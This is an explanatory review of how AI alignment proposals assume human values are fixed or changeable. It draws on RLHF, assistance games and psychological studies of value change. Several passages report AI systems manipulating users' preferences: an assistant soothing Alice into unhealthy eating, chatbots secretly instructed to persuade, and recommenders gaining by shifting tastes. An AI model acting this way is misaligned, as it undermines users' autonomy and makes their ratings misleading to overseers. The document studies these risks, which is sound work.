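# Whether AI alignment proposals treat human values as fixed or as open to change

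## What it means to treat human values as fixed or as changeable

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems act in line with what people want or value. Developers usually collect evidence of people's preferences, through choices, ratings or written principles, and train a system to act on it. But people change, so the evidence becomes outdated, and the system itself may cause some of the change. Every alignment proposal therefore rests on an assumption, usually unstated, about the malleability of human values, meaning how far, how easily and how lastingly they can change.

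*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difficulty with the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. Some time later, she tells it to forget the rule and order fast food. Refusing would overrule her for the sake of her earlier self, but complying would drop a safeguard she set up for this kind of moment.

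In a worse version of the example, the developers train the assistant to maximise Alice's future satisfaction, and it learns in training that soothing her worries about her health works better than urging her to eat well. It soothes her, she goes back to eating badly, and she is content. By the end Alice approves of everything the assistant did, though she would have been horrified at the start. Carroll and colleagues argue that even complete knowledge of both states of mind would not settle which one should have authority.

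### Preferences, values and their neighbours

A preference is a ranking of options that a person holds at a given time and shows in choices or ratings. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a thin concept, because it includes the order of the options but not the reasons for that order. The ranking is also ambiguous, since putting one option above another can mean that the person is disposed to choose it, likes it more, or has considered both and judged it better. Alice, for example, may like a burger more than a salad but judge the salad better, and on a tired evening she may choose either.

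A value is a more general and lasting view of what matters, which guides preferences across situations. Alice values health, for example. According to the psychologist Shalom Schwartz (2022), values are beliefs tied to feelings, and they refer to desirable goals and serve as standards. They also apply across situations, whereas attitudes concern a specific action, object or situation. The guide to the human values questions in the European Social Survey (2023) gives the example of honesty, which may matter at work, in sport, in politics and among friends. Alice's dislike of a particular burger chain is an attitude, and she could lose it next week without changing her values.

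Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney, then repeated some of the pairs in later sessions. People's moral judgements about the same pair sometimes changed between sessions. Someone whose answer changed may now give more weight to years on the waiting list, or may have been tired, and the answers alone do not show which.

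Finally, a meta-preference is a preference about one's own preferences. *An AGM Approach to Revising Preferences* (2021), a formal study of how a ranking should change when new preference information arrives, takes up the economist Amartya Sen's 1977 suggestion to rank preferences themselves when they conflict. Alice's original instruction is a clear example, because she wanted to eat well and also wanted her later wish for fast food not to count. Her instruction is therefore the best evidence in the story of how she would like the conflict settled, but meta-preferences can change too. When she cancels the rule, she may have reconsidered it, or she may be giving in to the temptation it was meant to block.

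Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, arrange most of these notions in layers that change at different speeds: short-term wants, practical goals, identity (where they place higher-order preferences) and abstract values. Hunger can change what a person wants within an hour, while a society's values shift as one generation replaces another. A developer can be right that values are stable and still build a system that serves short-term wants, because a log of Alice's food orders mostly records those wants.

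### New facts and new aims

Suppose Alice's doctor calls to say that the laboratory mixed up her blood sample with another patient's. She no longer has a medical reason for the diet, so she orders the burger. Her beliefs have changed, but she cares about the same things as before. An assistant that understood her aim has no reason to object, and it could have predicted her choice by asking what she would want if she knew the true result.

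Now suppose that Alice gets no news. Over a year of dinners with friends, she comes to care less about a long life and more about eating well with others. She orders the same food as in the case where the doctor called, but no fact settles whether the assistant should follow the earlier Alice or the later one, since neither is mistaken about anything.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues use "genuine value change" for changes in preference that don't come from learning. These include drift (change that no one chose), deliberate change (as when someone practises an art in order to appreciate it), and adaptation to oppressive or addictive surroundings. When preferences change through learning, developers can partly solve the problem by aiming at what the person would prefer if better informed. This doesn't work for genuine value change, because the later preferences are no better informed than the earlier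 ones. An AI that serves whatever the person currently wants risks shifting or manipulating those wants. Combining the wishes of past, present and future selves requires weights, and choosing them raises the same question of which self should count.

The two kinds of change are harder to tell apart than the blood test example suggests. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues group reflection with learning, because someone who thinks harder about what she wants ends up with a better-reasoned preference. That seems right when Alice notices that two of her goals clash. But reflection can also change what she cares about, and there is some reason to consider that value change an improvement. Much of the disagreement between alignment proposals is about how much weight to give that reason.

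There is also a practical obstacle in how many systems learn a reward function, a rule that scores outcomes to represent what a person wants. Carroll and colleagues point out that current methods for learning one pick up beliefs, moods and hunger along with preferences. They find it strange to count a change of belief as a change in the reward function, but add that modelling beliefs separately leaves developers to choose which beliefs to use when scoring outcomes. A system that scores outcomes by what a person happens to believe can gain by deceiving her, so a developer might instead score them by what she would think if her beliefs were correct. Keswani and colleagues draw a related conclusion from their kidney data, that methods which learn only from choices are poor at working out how and why someone changed their mind.

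### Three questions for any proposal

An alignment procedure draws on particular people's values as they stood at a particular time. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the most common way of aligning language models, annotators compare pairs of outputs. Developers train a reward model on these comparisons, then train the language model to score well on it. The preferences used are the annotators', so a given user may never have had a say. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) observe in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* that no new preferences are added after data collection stops, so the deployed model works from a snapshot. They find a similar assumption in personalised assistants, which take the user's currently inferred preferences as the target.

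Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, uses the term "performative target shift" for cases where a system's actions influence the preferences by which people later evaluate it. In these cases, a good rating is weak evidence that the system served people well. For example, if being soothed by the system leads Alice to value being soothed, she will rate the soothing highly.

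A developer who holds that no change in human values counts as improvement has to treat growth and corruption alike. Otherwise, the developer needs a criterion for telling which changes are improvements. Ammann (2023) argues in *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* that an AI can go wrong by causing illegitimate value change and also by preventing legitimate change, so the criterion is needed to avoid both errors.

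### Five assumptions

If human values are fixed, it does not matter when they are measured, an AI cannot change them, and the question of improving them does not arise. The remaining question is whether developers already know what the values are. If they think they do, they can learn a reward function once and optimise it from then on. If they think the values are fixed but hidden, the system has to infer them. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, for example, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2016, a person and a machine share a goal that only the person knows, and the machine learns it from the person's behaviour.

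If values move and the AI has no part in moving them, its job is to keep up. Tomašev and colleagues give their simulated assistants a simple rule for this:

M(t+1) = (1 − λ) M(t) + λ V(t)

V(t) is what the user values at time t, M(t) is the assistant's model of those values, and λ, between 0 and 1, is the speed of learning. If Alice's values shift once, an assistant with λ = 0.1 needs seven updates to close half the gap between M and V, and one with λ = 0.5 needs a single update. The update rule doesn't include any influence on the user. In the simulation, however, the assistant also pulls the user's values towards M, which is slightly out of date. The simulation was built largely to study the effects of this pull.

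Developers who accept that an AI can change people's values can respond differently depending on whether they are willing to judge which changes are improvements. Those who would rather not can try to shield people's values from the AI's influence. One objective that Carroll and colleagues examine has the AI satisfy a person's preferences at each moment, but only in ways that let those preferences develop as they would have if the AI had done nothing (the inaction baseline). Developers who accept that people improve their values partly by reflecting on them can have the AI help with that reflection. *Co-Constructing Alignment* (2026) takes this approach and calls for systems that help users articulate, negotiate and contest values as they arise.

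| Assumption about values | A proposal that fits it | What the AI would do for Alice |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed and known | Reward modelling from a single reading of her preferences | Keep to her first instruction and go on refusing fast food |
| Fixed but hidden | Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning | Treat both requests as clues to one lasting preference, and try to work out whether the burger is a lapse or the diet never suited her |
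| Moving by themselves, to be tracked | The updating rule of Tomašev and colleagues | Refuse at first, then give way as newer requests outweigh the old rule |
| Movable by the AI, to be shielded | The inaction-baseline objective of Carroll and colleagues | Order the meal only if that leaves her tastes to develop as they would have without it; neither soothe nor nag |
| Partly formed by reflection, to be assisted | *Co-Constructing Alignment* | Remind her of the rule and her reasons for it, ask whether her view has changed, and act on the answer |

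Which approach in the table is best depends on the case. If the example involved alcohol instead of fast food, and Alice were a recovering alcoholic, the flat refusal would look much wiser. Carroll and colleagues say of their own formal examples that a different story with the same mathematics can make an objectionable influence seem desirable. Helping Alice reflect also involves influence, because someone has to decide which of her old reasons the assistant brings up, and how often.

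### Fixing one thing while another moves

Calling human values "fixed" is unclear unless we specify what is fixed. A developer may fix a text, a procedure or a target, and in each case the person may keep changing.

A constitution is a written statement of principles that developers use to train or guide an AI model. It stays the same between revisions while the model's users change. Tomašev and colleagues add a fixed constitution to their mathematical model of users and an assistant. The assistant's picture of each user then settles at a weighted average of the user's values and the constitution, or halfway between them if the assistant learns from both at the same rate. Because the assistant also influences users, it steadily pulls their values towards the constitution, so in this model a fixed text itself causes values to change. The way a principle applies can also change while its wording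 stays the same. *The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that AI systems in wide use change what terms like "honesty" mean in practice, for instance by raising the question of whether a human wrote a given text.

Other proposals fix the procedure and let its results vary. Großmann discusses Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling's proposal to align AI with principles produced by a fair process rather than with a fixed set of values. He finds this more plausible than assuming a single correct value system, but objects that the difficulty then becomes defining a fair process. A fixed target can also give a system a reason to change the person. For example, an assistant that scores well only when Alice keeps her original diet can raise its score by influencing her appetite.

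### The question since 2004

Writers on alignment raised the issue of changing values early, but the methods that later became standard mostly did not address it. In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed coherent extrapolated volition, which would direct an AI by what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. The 2016 work on hidden goals focused on uncertainty about what people want but assumed that their wants stay the same. RLHF followed in 2017, and in 2022 developers used it to train language models to follow instructions. Constitutional AI, which trains models on written principles, appeared the same year. The issue returned with recommender systems, because they interact with the same people for years, and in 2022 Carroll and co-authors formalised how such a system can gain by shifting its users' preferences. By 2024 Carroll and colleagues had extended the analysis to alignment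 in general and given the name "static-preference assumption" to the practice of treating one unchanging set of preferences as the target. In 2025 Tzeng and Dignum, in *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values*, called for systems that reason about values over the long term, and Keswani and colleagues measured how much moral preferences change within two weeks. In 2026 Kanwal and Tran argued that alignment should become the governing of how AI shapes people's values over time, and Tomašev and colleagues moved the analysis from single users to whole populations. Großmann, also in 2026, included the changeability of values among his reasons for concluding that alignment is not a well-defined goal.

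## How far human values move, with and without AI

Some psychologists report that adults' values barely change over a decade, while others report that a chatbot can change them in five minutes. Both can be right, because the long-term studies measure what matters to people in life, while the chatbot studies often measure how people judge a particular case. The harm from assuming that preferences are static therefore depends on whether a developer has measured general values or judgments about particular cases.

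### How psychologists measure values

Most of this research uses Schwartz's theory of ten basic values. *Changing Personal Values through Value-Manipulation Tasks* (Russo, Danioni and colleagues, 2022) describes each value by its goal. The goal of power is status and dominance, that of benevolence is the welfare of people one is close to, and that of universalism is the welfare of everyone and of nature. The other values are achievement, hedonism, stimulation, self-direction, tradition, conformity and security. Schwartz arranges the ten in a circle, where neighbours, such as benevolence and universalism, tend to go together and opposites, such as benevolence and power, conflict. He also sorts them into four broad groups: openness to change, self-enhancement (power and achievement), conservation (tradition, conformity and security) and self-transcendence (benevolence and universalism).

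The current version of his questionnaire has 57 short portraits of people, three for each of 19 narrower values. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) uses it to test the effect of chatbots and explains the scoring. Respondents rate how much each person is like them, from 1 (not at all) to 6 (very much). Researchers then subtract the respondent's average rating from every score, since someone who rates everything 5 has the same priorities as someone who rates everything 3. The scores are therefore relative, so when one value goes up the others go down, even if the person cares about them as much as before.

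Psychologists measure change in these scores in two ways. "Mean-level change" is how far the average moves, and "rank-order stability" is the degree to which people keep their places relative to one another. If everyone in a country comes to rate security half a point higher, the average moves but the correlation between old and new scores stays at 1. If half of them move up a point and half move down a point, the average stays the same but the ranking changes. A company that trains one model for everybody may care mostly about the average, but a steady national average doesn't show that the single user of a personal assistant has kept the same values.

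### Twelve years of Dutch adults

Leijen, van Herk and Bardi (2022), in *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, followed 1,599 people in a Dutch internet panel, aged 16 to 84 at the start, who had answered the same values questions seven times between 2008 and 2020. The panel used an older list of values by the psychologist Milton Rokeach, which Leijen and colleagues regrouped to match nine of Schwartz's ten values.

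On average, people's rankings of the nine values in 2008 had a correlation of 0.61 with their own rankings in 2020, where 1 would mean an identical order and 0 no relation. The correlation was highest among the baby boomers, at 0.64, and lowest among the Millennials, at 0.48. The Millennials were 21 on average in 2008.

Rank-order stability over the 12 years was lower, averaging 0.44 across the nine values. Self-direction was the most stable and power the least. *Are values stable throughout adulthood?*, a study of two German panels, cites earlier Australian research that found the same two values at the extremes after only two years.

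The correlation of 0.44 looks low for something that theory treats as stable, probably in large part because of measurement error. The average correlation was already only 0.53 after one year, between 2008 and 2009, and people are unlikely to have overhauled their values in twelve months and then kept them almost unchanged for eleven years. Two of the nine values were measured with one question each, and people answer such questions a little differently from day to day. If we treat the one-year figure as the ceiling, 0.44 / 0.53, or about 0.83, is a rough estimate of how stable people's real standing was.

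Average values changed mostly among the young. In the growth curves that Leijen and colleagues fitted, Millennials' score for stimulation fell by about 0.05 points a year relative to the oldest generation, or about 0.65 points over the whole period on a seven-point scale. Their score for power also fell, while their scores for security, self-direction, universalism and benevolence rose. Each older generation changed less. Millennials rated hedonism about half a point higher than the oldest generation did in 2008, but no generation's rating of it changed over the following 12 years.

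Leijen and colleagues conclude that differences in values between old and young come mainly from generation, though young people's values also change somewhat with age. The evidence on the young is thin because only 106 Millennials took part in all seven surveys. Across all generations, the people who took part in all seven made up about a quarter of the original panel and were on average older and slightly better educated than the rest.

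*Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults* (2024), by another team using the same panel, instead reports few differences between birth cohorts and finds that individuals keep changing until late adulthood. The disagreement may come partly from the choice of respondents. The 2024 study covers 10,860 people aged 25 to 70, including many who answered only once or twice, so it leaves out the youngest adults and keeps those who later dropped out. In addition, because a person's age is the current year minus the year of birth, even 12 years of data cannot fully separate the effects of growing older, belonging to a generation and living through particular events. Leijen and colleagues themselves mention the 2008 financial crisis and the fear of terrorism as possible reasons for the rise in security.

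European research gives some support to the generational view. According to Univers' *Atlas of European Values*, an article about a long-running European survey, most people's answers to questions about political systems, abortion or euthanasia stay nearly the same throughout their lives, and the greatest change occurs between generations. Kanwal and Tran cite the political scientist Ronald Inglehart, who attributed this to conditions early in life, such as economic security. If he is right, an assistant could serve each adult user well by assuming that their values are fixed, but a model that kept the same principles for thirty years would no longer reflect the values of the population.

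### Attempts to change values on purpose

Values that are stable in ordinary life may still change under deliberate pressure. Russo and colleagues reviewed 25 experiments, published between 1998 and 2019, in which researchers tried to change how important people considered some value. People generally changed their ratings, with small to medium effects. More than half of the experiments aimed only to raise self-transcendence, which most people already regard as admirable.

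In one experiment, pictures of Western culture raised the importance that bicultural students in China gave to personal success and independence, while pictures of Chinese culture raised the importance of social values. In experiments by Gregory Maio and James Olson, just writing down their reasons for holding a value changed how people rated it. Maio and Olson argue that people absorb widely shared values without needing to defend them, and so may have few arguments ready when someone asks. On this account, practice in defending a value should protect it. In a related experiment, people who had argued about equality before reading an essay against it then gave it more importance than a control group did.

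The review offers little evidence on how long such changes last, because only two of its 14 articles included a later follow-up. In one, Israeli students spent half an hour reading about the benefits of helping others, recalling times when they had done so and writing an essay to persuade others of its importance. Their self-transcendence values were still higher four weeks later. In the other, the rise persisted after three months for only three values, and Japanese politics in those years may have reinforced two of them. Most participants were students, and Russo and colleagues warn that journals may not have published failed experiments.

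In a model by Anat Bardi and Robin Goodwin, a cue such as a song or a picture can make a value more prominent for a while without the person noticing. The effect fades unless the cue keeps returning or the person consciously reconsiders the value. A single conversation with a chatbot would then do little to change someone's values lastingly, though years of daily conversations might change them a lot.

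### When the same person judges the same case differently

People's judgements about particular cases are much closer than their general values to the data that developers collect. In their kidney study, Keswani and colleagues tracked such judgements over three to five sessions within two weeks. They recruited 1,410 people and analysed the 404 who passed the attention checks and completed at least three sessions. In each session, participants made sixty choices between two patients, who differed in up to eight respects: child dependents, expected years of life gained, past drinking, past violent crimes, obesity, expected working hours, years on the waiting list and the risk of rejecting the organ. Six pairs appeared twice in every session, with the layout shuffled so that people would not recognise them.

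For each repeated pair, Keswani and colleagues counted how often a participant gave their more common answer. On average, participants gave a different answer 6 to 20% of the time, depending on the pair. They were most consistent when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient and less consistent when the features were more evenly split.

The researchers also wanted to know whether the rule behind the answers had changed. They fitted a simple statistical model to each person's sixty answers in a session, then had the models from two sessions predict the same 10,000 random pairs. They scored the agreement, in essence, as

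stability = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two models agree on 80% of pairs and chance alone would give 50%, the stability is 0.6. Stability fell only slightly as the time between sessions grew (a correlation of −0.12). Sixty answers are also few for estimating eight feature weights, so some disagreement between sessions is likely even for a person whose rule never changes.

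Keswani and colleagues try to tell a changed view from noise by combining the two measures. Some people waver on hard pairs but use the same rule throughout, and others answer the repeated pairs steadily while their rule shifts. Splitting the sample at the median of each measure gave 147 people who were stable on both, 153 who were unstable on both and about 50 in each of the mixed groups. (A median split labels roughly half of any sample unstable, so the labels compare people with one another and say little about how unstable anyone is.)

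People with steady answers relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. Those whose answers wavered but whose rule stayed the same weighed many features throughout. Those whose answers and rule both changed also used many features, but they kept changing the weights and answered faster than the second group. Across the whole sample, people wavered more on pairs that were hard by their own standards. Keswani and colleagues take this as evidence that the instability partly reflects how people think and is not just random error.

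Even so, the pattern does not show whose view changed. Someone who relies on fewer features may have got tired and taken a shortcut, in which case a developer should ignore the later answers. The person may also have worked out what matters most by making the choices, in which case the later answers are the better guide. Both explanations predict the same data, so the researchers recommend asking people for their reasons. Their design also makes it possible to measure how often a person gives two different answers to the same pair within one session. Such a reversal is probably not a change of mind, so the rate would be a useful baseline for noise, but the published stability score pools these reversals with those between sessions.

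Participants who were unstable on both measures were harder to predict than those who were stable on both. The error rate was 16 percentage points higher for models trained on each participant's own answers, and 5 points higher for a language model trained on everyone's answers together. These gaps could arise without any change in views, because a person who answers partly at random is hard to predict at any time. Better evidence of change comes from tests in which a model was trained on one session and tested on later ones. For the most unstable group, errors rose with the number of questions since training, and the rise was significant in three of four tests. Random answering at a constant rate would not cause that rise.

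### A chatbot that sets out to persuade

If people change about a tenth of their answers without being pushed, an experiment on AI has to show change beyond that. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) recruited 53 young adults (average age 23) through the University of Hong Kong. Each rated eight mildly immoral acts, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly, from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). After each rating, the participant talked with a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the act again. In four of the eight rounds, the chatbot discussed the act and had secret instructions to shift the rating. In the other four, it discussed something unrelated, such as whether the participant preferred dogs or cats. Forty-seven participants rated all eight acts once more about two weeks later.

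The chatbot's instructions depended on the initial rating. If it was above 5, the chatbot argued for leniency, and if it was below 5, for strictness. These are the mean ratings:

| Condition | Before | Right after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for strictness (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Chatbot argued for leniency (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Unrelated chat (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

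The design is vulnerable to regression to the mean. Someone who feels that an act is about a 6 will sometimes rate it 8 and sometimes 4. A person who gave an 8 will probably give a lower rating next time without any persuasion, and the chatbot argued for leniency in these cases. Ratings would therefore drift in the chatbot's direction even if it had no influence. The drift doesn't show up in the control group's average because high initial ratings tend to fall and low ones tend to rise, so the changes cancel out.

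Teng and colleagues checked for the problem by splitting the control cases in the same way. Right after the unrelated chats, ratings had not moved significantly whether they began high or low, so regression is a poor explanation for the immediate shift. The two-week result is less secure. By then the control cases that began above 5 had fallen significantly without persuasion, while the persuaded ones stayed near the level they had reached after the chat, so the gap between the two had narrowed. Teng and colleagues tested the change during the chat and the change afterwards separately. They did not compare the whole two-week change with that of control cases with similar starting points, so their tests don't show how much of the persuasion survived. They also describe the effect as growing over the two weeks, but the ratings right after the chat and at follow-up did not differ significantly.

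Another reason for caution is that the researchers deliberately chose acts that people found moderately immoral and felt only moderately sure about. Kanwal and Tran note from earlier research that making a choice changes people's preferences most when those preferences were weak or uncertain to begin with, and persuasion may work in a similar way. The same chatbot might not have changed people's views on torture. Because the control chats were unrelated to the acts, the experiment also cannot separate the effect of the chatbot's arguments from the effect of thinking about an act for five minutes. Participants' views on how much punishment the wrongdoer deserved changed much less consistently. Although the paper's title refers to moral values, the study measured only how a small group of young people judged eight cases.

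*Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues* (Williams-Ceci and colleagues, 2026) reports larger experiments on attitudes, in which more than 2,500 people wrote about contested questions with an autocomplete tool that favoured one side. Participants' attitudes moved towards that side. Most did not notice the influence, and warning them about the bias did not prevent the shift. As Rahman and colleagues point out, the interactive tool moved attitudes more than the same suggestions shown as plain text, so the content of the suggestions cannot explain the whole effect.

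*Longitudinal analysis of the relation between changes in human values* (2025) tracked people's values alongside their attitudes to marriage, income equality, foreigners and euthanasia. Both were fairly stable, and values influenced attitudes more than attitudes influenced values. An AI that changes someone's mind about one policy has therefore probably not changed their underlying values much.

### A chatbot with no side to take

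Rahman and colleagues tested something closer to normal use than a chatbot with secret instructions to persuade people. They asked 200 American adults to write advice on real dilemmas from the discussion site Reddit. In one, someone has to choose between a better-paid job elsewhere and staying in a city with a partner. Each participant advised on three dilemmas and filled in a different third of Schwartz's questionnaire after each.

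The groups differed only on the middle dilemma. Three groups of 50 discussed it for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which had instructions to act as a "thinking partner", to recommend nothing and to promote no values. A control group of 50 read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations. The researchers then compared how far each group had moved on a scale from social to personal focus:

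personal focus = (4 × openness to change + 3 × self-enhancement) / 7 − (5 × conservation + 5 × self-transcendence) / 10

The weight for each group of values is its number of questions, and a score of zero means equal emphasis on personal and social concerns.

After the conversation, people who had talked to ChatGPT had moved 0.43 points further towards personal focus than the control group, compared with 0.38 for Claude and 0.31 for Gemini. These effects are moderate, about as large as those of exercises psychologists designed to change values. On the next dilemma, with no AI, the differences had shrunk to between −0.06 and +0.08, partly because the control group's score rose a little in each round.

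After the conversation, people gave more weight to success and status (self-enhancement), which accounted for nearly all of the shift. Their relative scores for concern for others (self-transcendence) fell, but largely because of the scoring described above, since their raw ratings of those values hardly changed.

It is unclear why three different models pushed people in the same direction. Rahman and colleagues suggest that the models share a Western, individualistic outlook, which affects what considerations they raise and how much they say about each one. This explanation fits the direction of the shift, but the experiment did not test it. The conversations also took nearly four minutes longer than reading the summary, so extra thinking time could explain some of the difference. The researchers did not score which course of action people recommended, so it is unknown whether the shift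 changed anyone's advice. Participants' opinions of the chatbot did not predict how far they moved, so a developer could not detect this kind of influence by asking users whether they were satisfied.

Longer use of AI can change what people want from it. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) analysed 981 people who talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over 28 days, in a study run with OpenAI. The researchers randomly assigned them to personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their own choice. Before and after the 28 days, participants said whether they would choose an AI, and whether they would choose a human, to discuss personal issues. The share choosing AI rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, and the share choosing a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5%. Among people assigned personal topics, the share choosing AI rose from 31.6% to 43.2%,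 while it hardly changed among those assigned impersonal topics.

Random assignment makes it likely that the personal conversations caused the difference. But every group used AI, so the study cannot show how preferences would have developed without it, and it relied on what people said they would do. It is also unclear whether anyone's values changed. In separate experiments by the same team, people who had a five-minute emotional conversation with an AI found it more supportive than they had expected. Someone who turns to AI for that reason has learned something about AI and may still want the same things from a confidant. But a person who then confides less in friends may come to care less about friendship, and 28 days is too short to find out. In the month-long study, people whose chatbot validated their feelings more often were also more likely to choose AI at the end. Shi and colleagues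 did not vary that behaviour experimentally, so lonely people may have prompted the chatbot to validate them more.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma and colleagues, 2026) examines how often the conditions for such influence arise in real conversations. It used automated methods to search about 1.5 million conversations with Claude for exchanges that could distort users' picture of reality, lead them to value judgements that were not really their own, or prompt them to act against their values. Severe cases made up fewer than one in a thousand conversations, with higher rates in personal matters such as relationships. Examples include Claude passing a firm moral verdict on someone's partner, or writing an entire personal message that the user apparently sent word for word. Users rated these conversations higher than others. Because so many people use AI, even this low rate amounts to many conversations.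 But the transcripts show only the potential for harm, and the study did not measure users' values before and after.

### What moves, and for how long

The studies use different scales, so their numbers cannot be ranked directly. Roughly, though, the more general the thing a study measures, the less evidence there is that AI has a lasting effect on it.

| Layer | Movement without AI | Movement with AI | Duration of the AI effect |
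|---|---|---|---|
| Judgements of particular cases | 6 to 20% of repeated answers differ within two weeks (Keswani and colleagues) | About 0.5 to 1.25 points out of 9 after five minutes of persuasion (Teng and colleagues) | Perhaps two weeks, with an uncertain part due to regression to the mean |
| Attitudes and preferences on one subject | Slow change over years (*Longitudinal analysis of the relation between changes in human values*) | Towards the side a writing tool favours; 6.5 percentage points more people would confide in AI after a month (Shi and colleagues) | Present at the end of the month; no later check |
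| Value priorities while making a decision | Small to medium effects of deliberate exercises, in one case for four weeks (Russo and colleagues) | 0.31 to 0.43 points on a six-point scale (Rahman and colleagues) | Gone by the next task |
| A person's lasting order of values | Correlation of about 0.6 over 12 years, lower for young adults (Leijen and colleagues) | Not measured | Unknown |

A brief shift in priorities can still matter if it coincides with a decision. A person who weighs career against family with a chatbot's help and then accepts a job has to live with the result, even if the extra weight they gave to success is gone an hour later. Brief shifts also make it harder for developers to measure users' values, because an assistant that asks about them at the end of a conversation will partly measure its own influence. Rahman and colleagues suggest measuring them before the conversation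 or some time after it.

The empty row in the table is the most important gap. To fill it, researchers would need to randomly assign people to use an AI system or go without it, give both groups the same values questionnaire for a year or more, and test them again after the use had stopped. Bardi and Goodwin's model predicts that a cue's effect lasts only if the cue recurs, and an assistant that someone consults every day meets this condition far better than any laboratory exercise. Daily shifts of the kind Rahman and colleagues found could well cancel out, or people could get used to them, but the shifts could also accumulate.

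Researchers also lack a direct comparison between AI and human influence. Teng and colleagues suggest that persuasion by AI may last longer than persuasion by people, because an earlier study found that conformity to other people's opinions fades within about three days. But that study used a different task, and nobody in the Hong Kong experiment talked to a human persuader, so the result may be due more to five minutes of good arguments than to AI.

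Another gap in the AI experiments described here is that they recruited adults, with average ages of around 40 in the month-long study and 23 in Hong Kong. Russo and colleagues report that values change most in adolescence, when people form their identities, and in the Dutch panel the youngest generation changed most. The experiments may therefore understate AI's effect on people whose values are still forming.

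## Preference learning from a single reading of what people want

Preference learning means inferring what people want from their choices or ratings, then training an AI system to provide it. The ratings are mostly judgements of particular cases, and these judgements change more easily than general values do. To account for such changes, a developer would need at least the date of each rating, which RLHF does not use.

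### Where time drops out

The procedure starts with a language model that can already follow instructions. Given a prompt x, the model writes two responses, and an annotator picks the better one. Developers save the prompt, the winning response y_w and the losing response y_l. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) represents the dataset as a list of these triples, with no entry for who chose or when.

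Developers then turn the choices into scores. They assume that each response has a score R(x, y), and that the larger the gap between two scores, the more reliably people pick the higher one. The usual formula, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, is

P(y_w preferred to y_l) = σ(R(x, y_w) − R(x, y_l)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Two responses with equal scores each win half the time. A response that leads by 1 point wins 73% of the time, and one that leads by 3 points wins 95%. The reward model is a neural network that outputs the score R. Developers adjust it to make the recorded choices as probable as possible by maximising the sum of log σ(R(x, y_w) − R(x, y_l)) over all the triples.

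Finally, they train the language model to write responses that score well:

maximise the average of R(x, y) − k × (distance from the starting model)

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the penalty, whose strength k the developers choose, keeps the model from drifting too far from its starting point. The penalty is used because the reward model is reliable only for responses similar to those the annotators compared. Tomašev and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Gao and co-authors in which optimizing too hard against a learned reward model produced scores that no longer reflected real performance.

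The reward model R depends only on a prompt and a response, so it does not account for when a person made a judgment. Developers could keep the dates in the dataset, but the formula would not use them. If a person changes her mind about a response to a given prompt, the model still assigns that response a single score.

Suppose Alice compares a salad and a burger many times in January and again in June, picking the salad 90% of the time in January and 30% in June. Fitted to each month separately, the formula puts the salad 2.2 points ahead in January and 0.85 points behind in June. Fitted to both months together, with equal numbers of answers from each, it puts the salad 0.4 points ahead, because the combined salad rate is 60%. This pooled score represents a mild preference for salad that Alice had in neither month, and an assistant trained on it would keep suggesting salad in June.

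The Bradley–Terry formula is the two-option case of Boltzmann rationality, a more general assumption that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe. Under this assumption, the probability of a choice c is proportional to exp(β × U(c)), where U(c) is how good the choice is for the person and β is how consistently the person picks the best option. At β = 0 people choose at random, and as β grows they come closer to always choosing the best. A model of this kind with one fixed U can explain Alice's burgers in June only as mistakes.

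### What the assumption permits

If preferences do not change, developers can collect preference data once. Keswani and colleagues describe one-time elicitation as the standard approach to building AI that follows people's moral preferences. Developers can also pool ratings from different dates and different people to get more data for a single reward model. If new ratings differ from old ones, they can treat the difference as error and average it out.

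Averaging is often the right response, since people in the kidney study frequently reversed their own answers. But a mismatch between a reward model and fresh ratings can have other causes. The reward model may be unreliable. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* explains that some reward models reverse their ranking of two responses when someone rewords the text without changing its meaning. The annotators may also have changed their minds, but the static-preference assumption rules this out before anyone has looked at the data.

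Collecting ratings only once has another drawback, which would remain even if values never changed. According to *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026), RLHF relies on judgements people make right after reading a response, before they have acted on it. Advice to resign from a job may read well but turn out badly six months later, when developers are no longer asking for ratings.

### Assistance games

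Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning is an assistance game, in which a robot helps a person while learning what they want. Both receive the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), where s is the state of the environment, a_H and a_R are the actions of the person and the robot, and θ represents what the person wants. The robot starts with a probability for each possible θ and updates these probabilities as it observes what the person does. While it is uncertain about θ, it can benefit from asking questions and accepting correction.

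This improves on a dataset that closes before deployment, because the assistant keeps learning during use. However, the game draws θ once, at the start, and never changes it. Suppose the assistant thinks Alice is equally likely to put health first or taste first, and expects her to choose accordingly nine times out of ten. Each salad she orders multiplies the odds of "health first" by nine, and each burger divides them by nine. If Alice orders twenty salads, changes her mind and then orders only burgers, the assistant needs to see twenty burgers just to get back to even odds. An assistant that allowed for a 1% chance of a change between meals would be about 90% sure of the new preference after three burgers.

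Letting θ change is the obvious repair, but the machine's reward depends on θ, so someone then has to decide which value of θ the machine should serve.

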